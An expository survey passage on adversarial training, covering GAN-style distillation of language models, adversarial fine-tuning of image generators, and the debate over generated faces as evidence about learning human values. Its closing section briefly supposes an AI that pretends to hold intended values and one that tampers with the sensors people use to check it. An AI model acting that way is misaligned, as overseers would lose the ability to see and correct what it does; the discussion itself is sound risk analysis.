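Adversarial training for text returned in 2025 for a different purpose, distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Companies that sell access to their best models usually provide text without probabilities. The standard method is likelihood training on the teacher's answers. In this setting, the true distribution is the teacher's distribution of answers to each prompt, and researchers can draw as many samples from it as they can afford.

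Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and answers to about 200,000 prompts from public chats. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), begins with one pass of likelihood training. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and a discriminator of the same size scores every answer. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's by minimising −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where σ is the logistic function. GRPO then updates the student. It subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score, divides by their standard deviation and makes the above-average answers more likely.

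Another model, GPT-4o, then rated each student answer and a reference answer it had written from 1 to 10. A score of 50 means the two answers were rated equally. These results are for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, on held-out chat prompts and on Dolly, a set of instructions from outside the training data. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Chat score | Chat length | Dolly score | Dolly length |
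|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student, likelihood | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student, GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

GAD scored higher than likelihood training for all five students and on all four sets of prompts. In almost every human comparison, people preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time. But a perfect copy of the teacher would match its score of 51.7, and the 14B GAD student scored higher than that. This student's answers are also a third longer than the teacher's on chat prompts and three-quarters longer on Dolly. GPT-4o's marking instructions mention the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. The likelihood-trained student is within 3% of the teacher's average length on both sets and shares more short word sequences with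 the teacher. So the judges preferred GAD's answers, but the few direct comparisons with the teacher's distribution favour likelihood training.

Chi and colleagues did not measure coverage, although they could have computed the perplexity of held-out teacher answers under each student, since both students are ordinary language models. Their closest test was a toy problem in which a single-peaked student imitated a teacher with several peaks. The likelihood-trained student spread its probability over all the outputs, while the GAD student concentrated on the peaks it could reach. They regard this concentration as an advantage for distillation.

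Theory predicts this behaviour. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) proves that the best possible score under GAD's loss is log(p_teacher/p_student) plus a constant for each prompt. That is the reward whose gradient reduces reverse KL, so GAD roughly estimates reverse KL from text alone. The estimate is inexact because GRPO rescales the scores and the discriminator isn't optimal.

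Ma and colleagues modified GAD by drawing half of each discriminator training batch from a store of comparisons with recent versions of the student, so that the discriminator would keep recognizing errors the student had temporarily stopped making. Three judge models rated two students on four sets of prompts, and the modified version scored higher than GAD in all 24 cases. The average gain for each pairing of student and judge was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. GAD's advantage over likelihood training in the same experiments ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

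The store slightly changes the target. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student already matches it, but the stored answers are split evenly. The discriminator's comparison set then contains 65% A and 35% B, so the best score for A exceeds that for B by log(0.8/0.65) − log(0.2/0.35), or 0.77. This difference would push the student to give A more often than the teacher does. In practice, the store covers only about 16 training steps, so the old and new answers should be similar and the error small.

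In one run, GAD's discriminator identified the teacher's answer in 89% of fresh comparisons, averaged over training. A fair test would have given 50% if the student had matched the teacher. The same teacher answers had appeared in earlier passes, so the discriminator may have recognised some of them, but the figure is no evidence that the two distributions had become hard to tell apart. Ma and colleagues generated the answers for their judges by always taking the most probable word, which gives only one answer per prompt, so variety can't be measured.

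*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified a conflict between GAD's two training steps. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of the student's answers, but the discriminator's loss discourages such differences. If the teacher's answer scores 0 and two student answers both score −1, the average loss is 0.31. If the student answers score 0 and −2, with the same mean, the loss rises to 0.41. About 8.5% of GAD's groups of eight answers had very little spread in their scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so it magnifies the noise in these groups.

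Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each group's scores towards the spacing of a Gaussian, then enlarged the bigger gaps before the update. The main results are again scores and win rates. For a 3-billion-parameter student on chat prompts, the judged score rose from 48.4 to 50.2 and the win rate against the reference answers rose from 25% to 45%. For the smallest student, with 1 billion parameters, plain GAD scored below likelihood training on the chat prompts (42.6 against 43.0).

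These gains may not require a live discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one answer per prompt from the student before any training and never updated the collection. After a short period of likelihood training, it used direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's old one. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, and trained ten times faster. Much of GAD's benefit may therefore come from using the student's own typical mistakes in training, which likelihood training on the teacher's answers never does.

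### When the likelihood can't be computed

The adversarial approach has a stronger justification for models that reason before answering. The probability of such a model's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, which is too large to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives an adversarial game from the likelihood of expert answers.

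Let r(a, q) be a learned reward for giving answer a to question q. Suppose the policy, the model being trained, maximises this reward minus β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The best policy gives answer a the probability p_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/β)/Z(q). Take the logarithm, average over the expert answers and differentiate with respect to the reward's parameters. The reference term drops out, and the gradient of log Z is an average over the policy's own answers, so the likelihood gradient is

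(1/β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers).

To increase the likelihood, training has to raise the reward of expert answers and lower the reward of the policy's answers, which is also what a discriminator learns to do. The derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward at every step. The working system, called RARO, departs further from the derivation by using one network as both policy and critic. As critic, the network compares an expert answer with a policy answer, and its task is to pick the expert's or declare a tie.

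Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), general mathematics problems and poetry. GPT-5 compared each generated poem with one by an expert. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks.

| Training | Countdown, correct | Mathematics, correct | Poetry, wins against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
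| Best other method without an answer checker | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Part of RARO's large lead over likelihood training is due to reasoning. The likelihood baseline learned to give the answer directly, while RARO learned to reason first, and on Countdown it tried combinations and backtracked when they failed. A second baseline, trained by likelihood on expert answers with added explanations, reached 48.6% on mathematics but only 12.5% on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suggest that the untrained model wrote poor explanations.

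These main results measure accuracy and judged quality, which are most of what matters for a mathematics problem with one right answer. But many good poems can fit the same prompt, and a policy that had learned a single successful style could win a quarter of its comparisons just as well as one that wrote in all the experts' styles.

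## Adversarial fine-tuning of finished image models, 2025 and 2026

Comparisons between GANs and diffusion models usually change the network, the number of sampling steps and the objective at once. For a cleaner test, researchers can take a finished diffusion or autoregressive model, train it a little longer with an adversarial loss, and compare it with a copy that had the same extra training on the original loss. Two methods from 2025 and 2026 substantially lowered FID with this kind of fine-tuning. The lower FIDs could mean that the models moved closer to the true distribution, or that they became sharper, concentrating on typical images much as guidance does.

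### The model as its own discriminator

Unlike a GAN's generator, diffusion and autoregressive models can compute probabilities, at least approximately, so Zheng and colleagues built a discriminator out of the model itself. Their method, Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO), starts with two copies of a finished model. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen and supplies generated images, and training changes only the other. The discriminator's output is

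D(x) = p_model(x) / (p_model(x) + p_ref(x)) = σ(log(p_model(x)/p_ref(x))),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is the usual one for a discriminator:

L = −E_data[log D(x)] − E_ref[log(1 − D(x))].

The idea of using a ratio to a frozen copy comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on human preferences.

As in a GAN, the best output is p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_ref(x)). D has that value everywhere only if p_model equals p_data, so a model with unlimited capacity would recover the true distribution. The gradient is

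∇L = ∫ (1 − D(x)) · (p_model(x) − p_data(x)) · ∇log p_model(x) dx.

Each gradient descent step raises the probability of images the model generates too rarely and lowers the probability of those it generates too often. The factor 1 − D(x) gives more weight to images the discriminator classifies as generated.

When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the generated images contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and the model follows half the likelihood gradient. The same holds in Goodfellow's 2014 analysis of a model that updates its frozen copy after every step. DDO updates the copy only after a whole round of training, so it gradually departs from likelihood training within each round.

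Diffusion models' probabilities take a lot of computation, so Zheng and colleagues replace the log-ratio with the difference between the two copies' denoising errors at one random noise level. An image counts as more probable under the trained copy if that copy removes the noise from it more accurately than the reference does. A network is rarely the best possible denoiser for its own samples, so with this substitute the generated images can influence training from the first step.

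These are the FIDs before and after DDO, all without guidance. EDM and EDM2 are diffusion models, and VAR is autoregressive.

| Model | Data | FID before | FID after | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | CIFAR-10, with class labels | 1.85 | 1.30 | 16 |
| EDM2-S | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.60 | 0.97 | 24 |
| EDM2-L | ImageNet, 512 × 512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 | 28 |
| VAR-d16 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 11.33 | 3.12 | 2 |
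| VAR-d30 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 4.74 | 1.79 | 2 |

The VAR rows overstate the practical gain. VAR normally samples only from the more probable image codes, and with that restriction the original models scored 3.62 and 2.17.

Zheng and colleagues also continued training on the original diffusion loss during the first CIFAR-10 round. FID did not improve, and it got worse if they discarded the optimiser's stored state. So more training alone doesn't explain the gains. Each round of the search lasted less than 1% of the original training, but it compared about 20 runs with different settings. For the 64-pixel ImageNet model, the runs together came to nearly three times the original training.

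The theory gives some protection against dropped modes. Zheng and colleagues prove that forward KL is at most a constant times √(L − L\*), where L\* is the lowest possible loss, as long as the ratios between the three distributions stay within fixed limits. The constant depends on how well the reference covers the data. If the reference gives some kind of image a thousandth of its true probability, the constant is at least 45, and if it never produces that kind of image, the bound gives no guarantee. Likelihood training usually provides a reference with good coverage, but after the first round the reference has itself been fine-tuned with DDO.

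### Overshooting the true distribution

The loss above doesn't work in practice. Log-probabilities of images can run to thousands of nats, so σ would return almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient would vanish. Zheng and colleagues therefore shrink the log-ratio by a factor β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and weight the second term by α:

L = −E_data[log σ(β log(p_model/p_ref))] − α E_ref[log(1 − σ(β log(p_model/p_ref)))].

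This changes the optimum. Setting the derivative to zero at each x gives

β log(p_model/p_ref) = log(p_data/(α p_ref)).

The discriminator still needs the same output as before, but β now shrinks the log-ratio that produces it, so the model has to exaggerate the ratio by a factor of 1/β. For the one value of α at which the probabilities add up to one, the optimum is

p_model ∝ p_data^(1/β) · p_ref^(1 − 1/β).

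Suppose 70% of real pet pictures show dogs and 30% show cats, and the reference produces 60% dogs and 40% cats. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.7²/0.6 ≈ 0.817 for dogs and 0.3²/0.4 = 0.225 for cats, which gives 78% dogs after normalizing.

| β | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |

At β = 0.02, the value used for the VAR models, a cat would appear in about one in six billion images at the optimum. These figures hold when α is about 1.02 at β = 0.5 and 1.11 at β = 0.1. For other values of α, the optimum has no closed formula, but Zheng and colleagues expect some range of them to shift it in the same direction.

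The formula also equals p_data · (p_data/p_ref)^(1/β − 1), up to a constant. Guidance similarly multiplies a distribution by a power of its ratio to a less informative one. However, guidance distorts even a perfect model, whereas here a perfect reference would make the ratio 1 everywhere, and the formula would reduce to p_data.

Repeating the rounds wouldn't correct the overshoot if each ran to its optimum. Each round would multiply the error, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/β. At β = 0.5 the share of dogs would alternate between 60% and 78% forever, and at smaller values of β the swings would grow.

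DDO works because training stops long before the optimum. The model passes through 70% dogs on its way from 60% to 99%, and the aim is to stop near 70%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the modified loss is useful early in a round but doesn't lead to the true distribution at the end.

They chose the stopping point by FID. For the 512-pixel ImageNet model, they measured FID after about every 262,000 training images in each run, and the best model from any run became the next reference. Over 28 rounds, they took about 13,000 measurements. If Inception-v3's features distinguish dogs from cats, a model that generates too many dogs will have a worse FID and won't be selected. But the frequency of an attribute that those features represent poorly could overshoot without affecting the selection.

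Guidance alone can produce nearly the same scores as DDO. Autoguidance steers a model away from the predictions of a smaller or less trained version of itself, and it gives EDM2-S an FID of 1.01 on 64-pixel ImageNet, against 0.97 for DDO. On 512-pixel ImageNet, the largest EDM2 reaches 1.25 with autoguidance, and the smaller EDM2-L reaches 1.26 with DDO. DDO takes less compute at sampling time because it needs no second network. But Zheng and colleagues report only FID and, for some models, the Inception Score, so their results don't establish whether DDO matches the data better or builds a kind of guidance into the weights.

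### Changing only the loss

Lin and colleagues provide a better test, because they measured precision and recall and ran the control with the old loss on both of their ImageNet models. Their continuous adversarial flow models start from flow matching, which trains a network to predict velocities along paths between images and noise. A training image x and a noise vector z define a straight path, x_t = (1 − t)x + tz, with velocity z − x. Many paths cross at any given point, so the network can't predict each velocity exactly. Squared error makes it predict the average velocity at that point, and a sampler turns noise into images by following this average from t = 1 back to t = 0.

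Other losses have the same optimum as squared error. If a is the prediction and b the velocity, every loss of the form (a − b)ᵀM(a − b) with a positive definite matrix M has its lowest expected value when the prediction is the mean velocity. But no real network reaches the optimum, and M affects which errors remain. In squared error M is the identity, so the loss penalizes an error that takes a sample off the thin surface of realistic images no more than an equally large error along the surface. Lin and colleagues believe this is why flow-matching models make so many malformed pictures without guidance.

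They replace the fixed loss with a discriminator D(x_t, t), which assigns a number to every point and time. The score of a velocity v is the rate at which D changes for a point moving at that velocity:

score(v) = ∇D · v + ∂D/∂t,

where ∇D is the slope of D with respect to position. The discriminator learns to give real velocities a score of +1 and the network's predictions a score of −1, while the network learns to get +1. Because the score is linear in v, the average score of the real velocities equals the score of their average. The network therefore has to match only the average, and the game has the same solution as flow matching.

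The discriminator could change the remaining errors by weighting them differently from squared error. Let v be the true average velocity at a point, G the network's prediction, and C the covariance of the real velocities there. If the discriminator's slope could take any value at each point, the best slope would be proportional to C⁻¹(v − G), and the prediction would move in that direction. Squared error moves it along v − G instead. The adversarial loss would therefore put the most weight on directions in which the real velocities hardly vary.

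In the earlier example of data on a line in a plane, the position at t = 0.5 determines the velocity across the line exactly but leaves the velocity along it with a variance of 2. The adversarial loss would correct errors across the line, which take samples off it, much more strongly than errors along it. A real discriminator can only approximate this, because its slopes must all come from one function and it has to learn them from samples.

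Lin and colleagues fine-tuned SiT, which generates compressed images, and JiT, which generates pixels directly. They updated the discriminator 16 times for every generator update. For SiT, they trained only the discriminator for the first two of ten epochs. The ten epochs count the images used to train either network, so the generator trained on only about half an epoch's worth. They trained the control on squared error for ten epochs. The rows with guidance come from the original models.

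| Model | Fine-tuning | Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | None | None | 8.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SiT | Squared error | None | 8.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SiT | Adversarial | None | 3.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| SiT | None | 1.2 | 3.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| JiT | None | None | 7.17 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| JiT | Squared error | None | 9.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| JiT | Adversarial | None | 3.57 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
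| JiT | None | 1.4 | 3.24 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The results for SiT suggest that adversarial fine-tuning brought its distribution closer to the true one. More squared-error training didn't help, so the lower FID must come from the change of loss. Precision and recall both rose, whereas guidance that gives the original SiT the same FID lowers its recall to 0.64. Interpolating between guidance settings gives the original a recall of about 0.66 at a precision of 0.71, so the adversarial loss added about 0.03 to recall.

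After adversarial fine-tuning, JiT looks more like a sharper model. Its precision rose by 0.06 and its recall fell by 0.02, and the original JiT with guidance of 1.4 does at least as well on all three scores. The recall difference of 0.01 between the fine-tuned model and the guided original may come from rounding, since the published scores are rounded to hundredths, but the scores show no sign of improvement beyond what mild guidance achieves. The JiT control is also less reliable than SiT's because it made the model clearly worse, although Lin and colleagues tried to reproduce the official training.

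Guidance still improved the fine-tuned models, so they had not reached the true distribution. A guidance scale of 1.3 improved the fine-tuned SiT's FID from 3.63 to 1.53, while the original SiT's best FID was 2.06, at a scale of 1.5. At those settings, the fine-tuned model had lower precision (0.78 against 0.83) and higher recall (0.64 against 0.59), so it needed less sharpening to get a good FID. Fine-tuning barely changed JiT's best guided FID, from 1.86 to 1.80.

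Unlike DDO, the method doesn't seem to depend on stopping at the right moment. After 20 epochs instead of 10, SiT's FID was 3.64. But the method is sensitive to other settings. FID was 3.68 with 32 discriminator updates per generator update, but with 8, training diverged and FID rose to 294.91. The discriminator apparently has to stay close to its optimum, as assumed in GAN theory. A learning rate five times as high also resulted in a high FID, 283.96.

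A smaller SiT trained from scratch with the adversarial loss improved more slowly per epoch than one trained by flow matching. When fine-tuning the large SiT, an adversarial epoch also took about 4.8 times as long as a flow-matching epoch. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for finished models.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Z-Image, a text-to-image model with 6 billion parameters. On GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the objects, colours and positions in the prompt, the adversarial version scored 0.71 without guidance and the flow-matching control 0.60, both with expanded prompts. With guidance, the scores were 0.85 and 0.81. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, the adversarial version scored 85.21 with guidance and the control 83.67, but the original Z-Image had scored 86.35. They attribute the lower score than the original's to differences in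 training data. Neither benchmark measures how much the pictures for one prompt vary.

Lin and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the generator will match the true distribution, especially in low-density regions, where the data contains outliers. The discriminator trains on few real examples from these regions, so it has little basis for correcting the generator there. Overall precision and recall wouldn't reveal much about these regions. Held-out likelihood would be more informative, but neither group reports it.

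### Adversarial flow models from scratch

The continuous method grew out of an earlier one that does train from scratch and can generate an image in a single step. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the instability of GANs to the fact that many mappings from noise to images produce the same distribution. An adversarial loss doesn't favour any of these mappings, so the generator can keep drifting between them.

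They add a transport loss, (1/n)‖G(z) − z‖², where n is the number of values in an image. It favours the mapping that moves each noise vector the least, which is unique under standard conditions. Without this loss, training of a standard transformer diverged, with FIDs between 172 and 178 after 20 epochs. With it, the best setting reached an FID of 54. The transport loss on its own would make the generator output its input noise, so its weight has to fall during training. After 100 epochs, FID was 29.4 with a constant weight and 8.51 with a decaying one.

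The table compares the largest version with SiT, which uses the same compressed images and nearly the same network. SiT's scores come from the continuous method's comparison.

| Model | Steps | Guidance | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 250 | None | 8.26 | 0.68 |
| SiT | 250 | 1.3 | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| SiT | 250 | 1.4 | 2.07 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial flow | 1 | None | 3.98 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial flow | 2 | None | 2.36 | 0.81 |

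The adversarial models, using only one or two sampling steps, do far better than unguided SiT. However, SiT with moderate guidance reaches about the same precision and a lower FID. In precision and FID, an unguided adversarial model resembles a guided flow-matching model, but it samples much faster.

Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better unguided images. A learned discriminator may measure differences between images better than squared distance does, and their loss is closer to Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is less sensitive to outliers than forward KL. This lower sensitivity is also a concern, because it can extend to real but rare content, like the ferrets in the pet example.

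Changing how a model represents images can also improve its unguided images, without an adversarial loss. RAE-XL, a diffusion model that works on DINOv2 features instead of the usual compressed images, has an unguided FID of 1.87. REPA-E, which trains the compressor together with SiT, reaches 1.69. Some of the apparent weakness of squared error may therefore come from how SiT represents images.

### Diversity after adversarial distillation

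The most common use of adversarial losses on finished image models is to distill a slow diffusion model into a fast student. These students can score better on FID than ordinary diffusion models. Zheng and colleagues list a one-step student with an FID of 1.11 on 64-pixel ImageNet, against 1.36 for a diffusion model of the same size that needs 511 network evaluations. The discriminator compares the student's output with real images, so the student can in principle correct some of its teacher's errors.

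FID doesn't show how varied the pictures for a single prompt are. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this variation in few-step students in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, using a measure called pass@k. If a model satisfies a prompt with probability q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over prompts.

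Suppose a teacher model has a 50% chance of satisfying any prompt on each attempt, while its student has a 95% chance on 60% of prompts and no chance on the rest. The student does better with one attempt per prompt, satisfying 57% of prompts on average compared with the teacher's 50%. But if each model gets ten attempts, the teacher satisfies 99.9% of prompts at least once and the student only 60%.

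Wang and colleagues compared five released students with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 pictures per prompt. For benchmarks with graded scores, they used the expected best score among k pictures. With one picture per prompt, every student scored higher than its teacher, but the teacher caught up within 256 pictures in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, a student trained for consistency, meaning it was trained to make the same final prediction from different points on the teacher's path.

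Pass@k measures success across prompts, so a student that always generated the same correct picture for each prompt would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared pictures by their CLIP features. On three prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its adversarially distilled student, "Turbo", both satisfied every time, the teacher's pictures were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's.

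The released students differ in architecture and training data as well as in their losses, so Wang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step student with three different losses:

| Method | Loss | Variety within a prompt | Best score of 64 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | Adversarial, against real images | Stable, but well below the teacher's | Peaked early, stayed below the teacher's |
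| DMD2 | Distribution matching and adversarial | Fell sharply during training | Rose, then fell |
| MeanFlow | Squared error on the teacher's average velocity | Nearly constant | Ended above the teacher's |

At the end of training, the ADD student was still ahead of its teacher with up to 16 pictures per prompt but behind with 32 or 64. The MeanFlow student stayed ahead throughout. All three students took four steps, so the small number of steps can't explain why the other two lost variety.

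ADD is a better test of a discriminator's effect than DMD2, because DMD2's distribution-matching term reduces reverse KL from the student to the teacher and could reduce the student's variety by itself. ADD's lower variety suggests that an adversarial loss can reduce variety without that term. Stronger guidance made DMD2's decline worse, but the decline also occurred at the lowest guidance setting.

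A distilled student model can lose variety in the first step of sampling. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) replaced the first step of a four-step Stable Diffusion 3 Medium student with the teacher's steps for the same interval. A diversity score based on DINOv3 features rose from 0.2142 to 0.3117, with an increase for 98 of 100 prompts, although the other three steps were unchanged. Replacing only the first step gave 91% of the gain available from replacing more steps. The later steps could therefore still produce varied pictures if they received varied starting points. A one-step generator has no later steps, so the same test can't separate early from late losses of variety there.

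The Turbo student is probably further from the true distribution than its teacher. Its pictures were much more alike than the teacher's, even on prompts where both models' pictures were all correct, whereas real photographs that fit a short prompt can differ in setting, viewpoint and lighting. Lower variety alone wouldn't prove this, because ADD's discriminator compares the student with real photographs and some of the teacher's variety may come from errors.

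## Generated faces in the argument over learning human values

Generated faces have also served as evidence in a debate about whether AI systems could learn human values. Katja Grace introduced them in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. One step in that argument is that even small differences between a machine's values and ours would be disastrous. Grace replied that image generators learn what faces look like without leaving out the nose.

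### The missing nose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that human values are fragile. If someone listed everything people value but forgot boredom, a machine that maximised what was on the list might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answered that this shows only what happens when a whole component is missing. A face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but trained generators almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that displayed faces made by StyleGAN, and said she had once seen one made of neon green goo. In her view, people working from memory might forget a whole component, such as the nose in a child's drawing or boredom in a list of human values, but a model fitted to many examples makes smaller errors.

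She uses d for the distance between the values a system learns and the intended values. People's values differ too, so if d is small enough, letting the system decide might be no worse than letting another person decide. More training data should make d smaller. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case d could be very large.

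The faces show that a network can learn a complicated concept that nobody has written down. They are weaker evidence that it has learned the whole distribution, because a GAN can omit entire kinds of content without any single picture looking wrong. A generator that spoiled 31% of its pictures would also produce eight good faces in a row about 5% of the time. Grace had seen many more than eight, but participants in Stein and colleagues' study still correctly judged whether most pictures were real or fake when the fakes came from the best face GAN.

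### Sampling a face and maximising a score

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he would take notice when the image a model rates as most facelike looks human. He accepted that AI can work out what a face is, but objected that a system pursuing a goal looks for the highest-scoring outcome, and the highest-scoring "face" might not resemble a person.

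Several commenters objected that face generators don't search for the most facelike image. GANs and diffusion models both draw samples instead. One commenter proposed defining the most facelike image as the one a generator makes from its most probable input, in which every random number is zero. For StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small datasets, that image was an ordinary human face.

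That test used only the generator, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone optimised an image against the discriminator. Setting the inputs to zero is the extreme case of truncation, which makes pictures cleaner and more typical, so we should expect an ordinary face. That face isn't necessarily the generator's most probable image, because an image's density also depends on how much the generator stretches or squeezes the noise around it.

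Soares's defenders thought that sampling was the wrong comparison. Someone who wants an excellent essay rather than a typical one has to be able to recognise quality beyond the usual range. Likewise, a machine that chooses among plans needs a function that scores their outcomes and stays accurate while the machine searches for the highest score. Grace's defenders answered that she had claimed that learned models don't leave out important features, not that such scores would stay accurate under a determined search. They also doubted that success requires a score no adversary can exploit.

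Sampling from a model and taking its most probable output can give very different results, even when the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence comes up only about once in 10²² attempts. A typical sequence has about 60 heads. A model that matches the coin's distribution exactly will therefore produce realistic sequences if we sample from it, but all heads if we take its most probable sequence.

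### What a discriminator's highest score means

Soares's challenge requires a score for facelikeness, which a GAN's discriminator does not reliably provide, though it seems an obvious source. The optimal discriminator's output depends on the generator as well as on real faces, and once the generated and real distributions matched, every face would get the same score.

While the generator is still imperfect, the highest score goes to whatever it makes too rarely. For example, if 1% of real portraits but only 0.1% of generated ones show someone in a diving mask, and the generator has no other faults, portraits with diving masks score highest.

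| Picture | Share of real portraits | Share of generated portraits | Optimal discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face in a diving mask | 1% | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| Any other face | 99% | 99.9% | 0.498 |
| Random static | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The picture that the discriminator scores as "most facelike" here would be one of a diver. If the generator learned to draw enough divers, their score would fall to 0.5. The discriminator therefore measures the generator's remaining errors rather than defining what a face is. To recover the density of real faces, we would have to multiply D/(1 − D) by the generator's density, which an ordinary GAN never computes.

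The last row is a bigger problem for a search. If neither the photographs nor the generated pictures ever look like static, the discriminator's output for static has no effect on its training loss, so its score there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Almost all possible images are of this kind, so a search for the highest score would mostly cover images unlike any the discriminator was trained on. A monstrous result wouldn't show that the GAN had failed to learn faces, although it would be a good reason not to use that discriminator as a goal.

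A GAN discriminator is trained only to distinguish real images from generated ones. *Discriminator Synthesis* (2021) used the features inside a trained discriminator to alter images and to create new ones from scratch. This shows that a discriminator contains useful information about images, but using its internal features to make images is different from maximising its final output.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) generated images using standard discriminative models, such as those that recognise what is in a picture. Optimising an image for such a model usually produces an adversarial pattern, which scores well without looking like anything. The paper instead optimised components of the image at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. Without further training of the models, this produced high-quality pictures with a balance of coarse and fine detail similar to that of natural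 images. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as the score. This method steers towards natural images, but an unrestricted search could still find the adversarial patterns.

### Errors that ordinary examples don't reveal

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who replied to Grace at length, distinguished two ways for a learned score to be slightly wrong. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the learned score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If s\* is the truly best outcome and s′ is the one with the highest learned score, then

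U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε.

Choosing by the learned score therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than choosing by the true score, however thorough the search. Errors of this kind are harmless when ε is small, as Grace suggested.

Jenner and Treutlein worried about a score that is almost exactly right in familiar situations and very wrong in a few others. In their example, a machine tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so everything looks fine when it isn't. If people reward what looks good, more training data of the same kind won't correct the score, because good outcomes and convincing fakes receive the same reward.

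Suppose one plan in a million has an absurdly inflated score. A machine that picks a plan at random will almost certainly avoid such plans. If it draws a million plans and takes the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of choosing an inflated one. With ten million plans the chance exceeds 99.99%, although the scores' average error is the same in all three cases.

Jenner and Treutlein concluded that the faces show only that AI can draw samples from an existing distribution. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance to sample from. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimise against a learned judge, but they pointed out that current face discriminators aren't robust to this. Their argument seems right about the limits of what the faces show, but it doesn't refute Grace's narrower point that learning from examples avoids the crude omissions Yudkowsky described.

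Zack Davis returned to the dispute in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), where he asked whether researchers can remove the errors that a search would exploit. The best-known are adversarial examples, pictures whose pixel changes are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. In 2018 Yudkowsky had predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep such "squiggles" in what they learn, even with more computing power. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that larger networks and more data would probably remove them if training included the altered pictures.

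An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis describes, shows how hard the errors can be to find. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million examples, it made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. Its boundary was an ellipsoid. To classify every point correctly, the ellipsoid had to lie between the spheres in every direction, but along most of its axes it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, but random sampling had practically no chance of finding them.

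Other results support Christiano's view. Gaziv and colleagues hardened image classifiers by training them on altered pictures, then searched for small changes to pictures that would alter the classifiers' answers. These changes also altered what people reported seeing when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes measured at most 30 as a distance in pixel values, whereas two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. Hardening had made the classifiers' mistakes much more like human ones, and Davis took this as a tentative sign that researchers can remove the squiggles.

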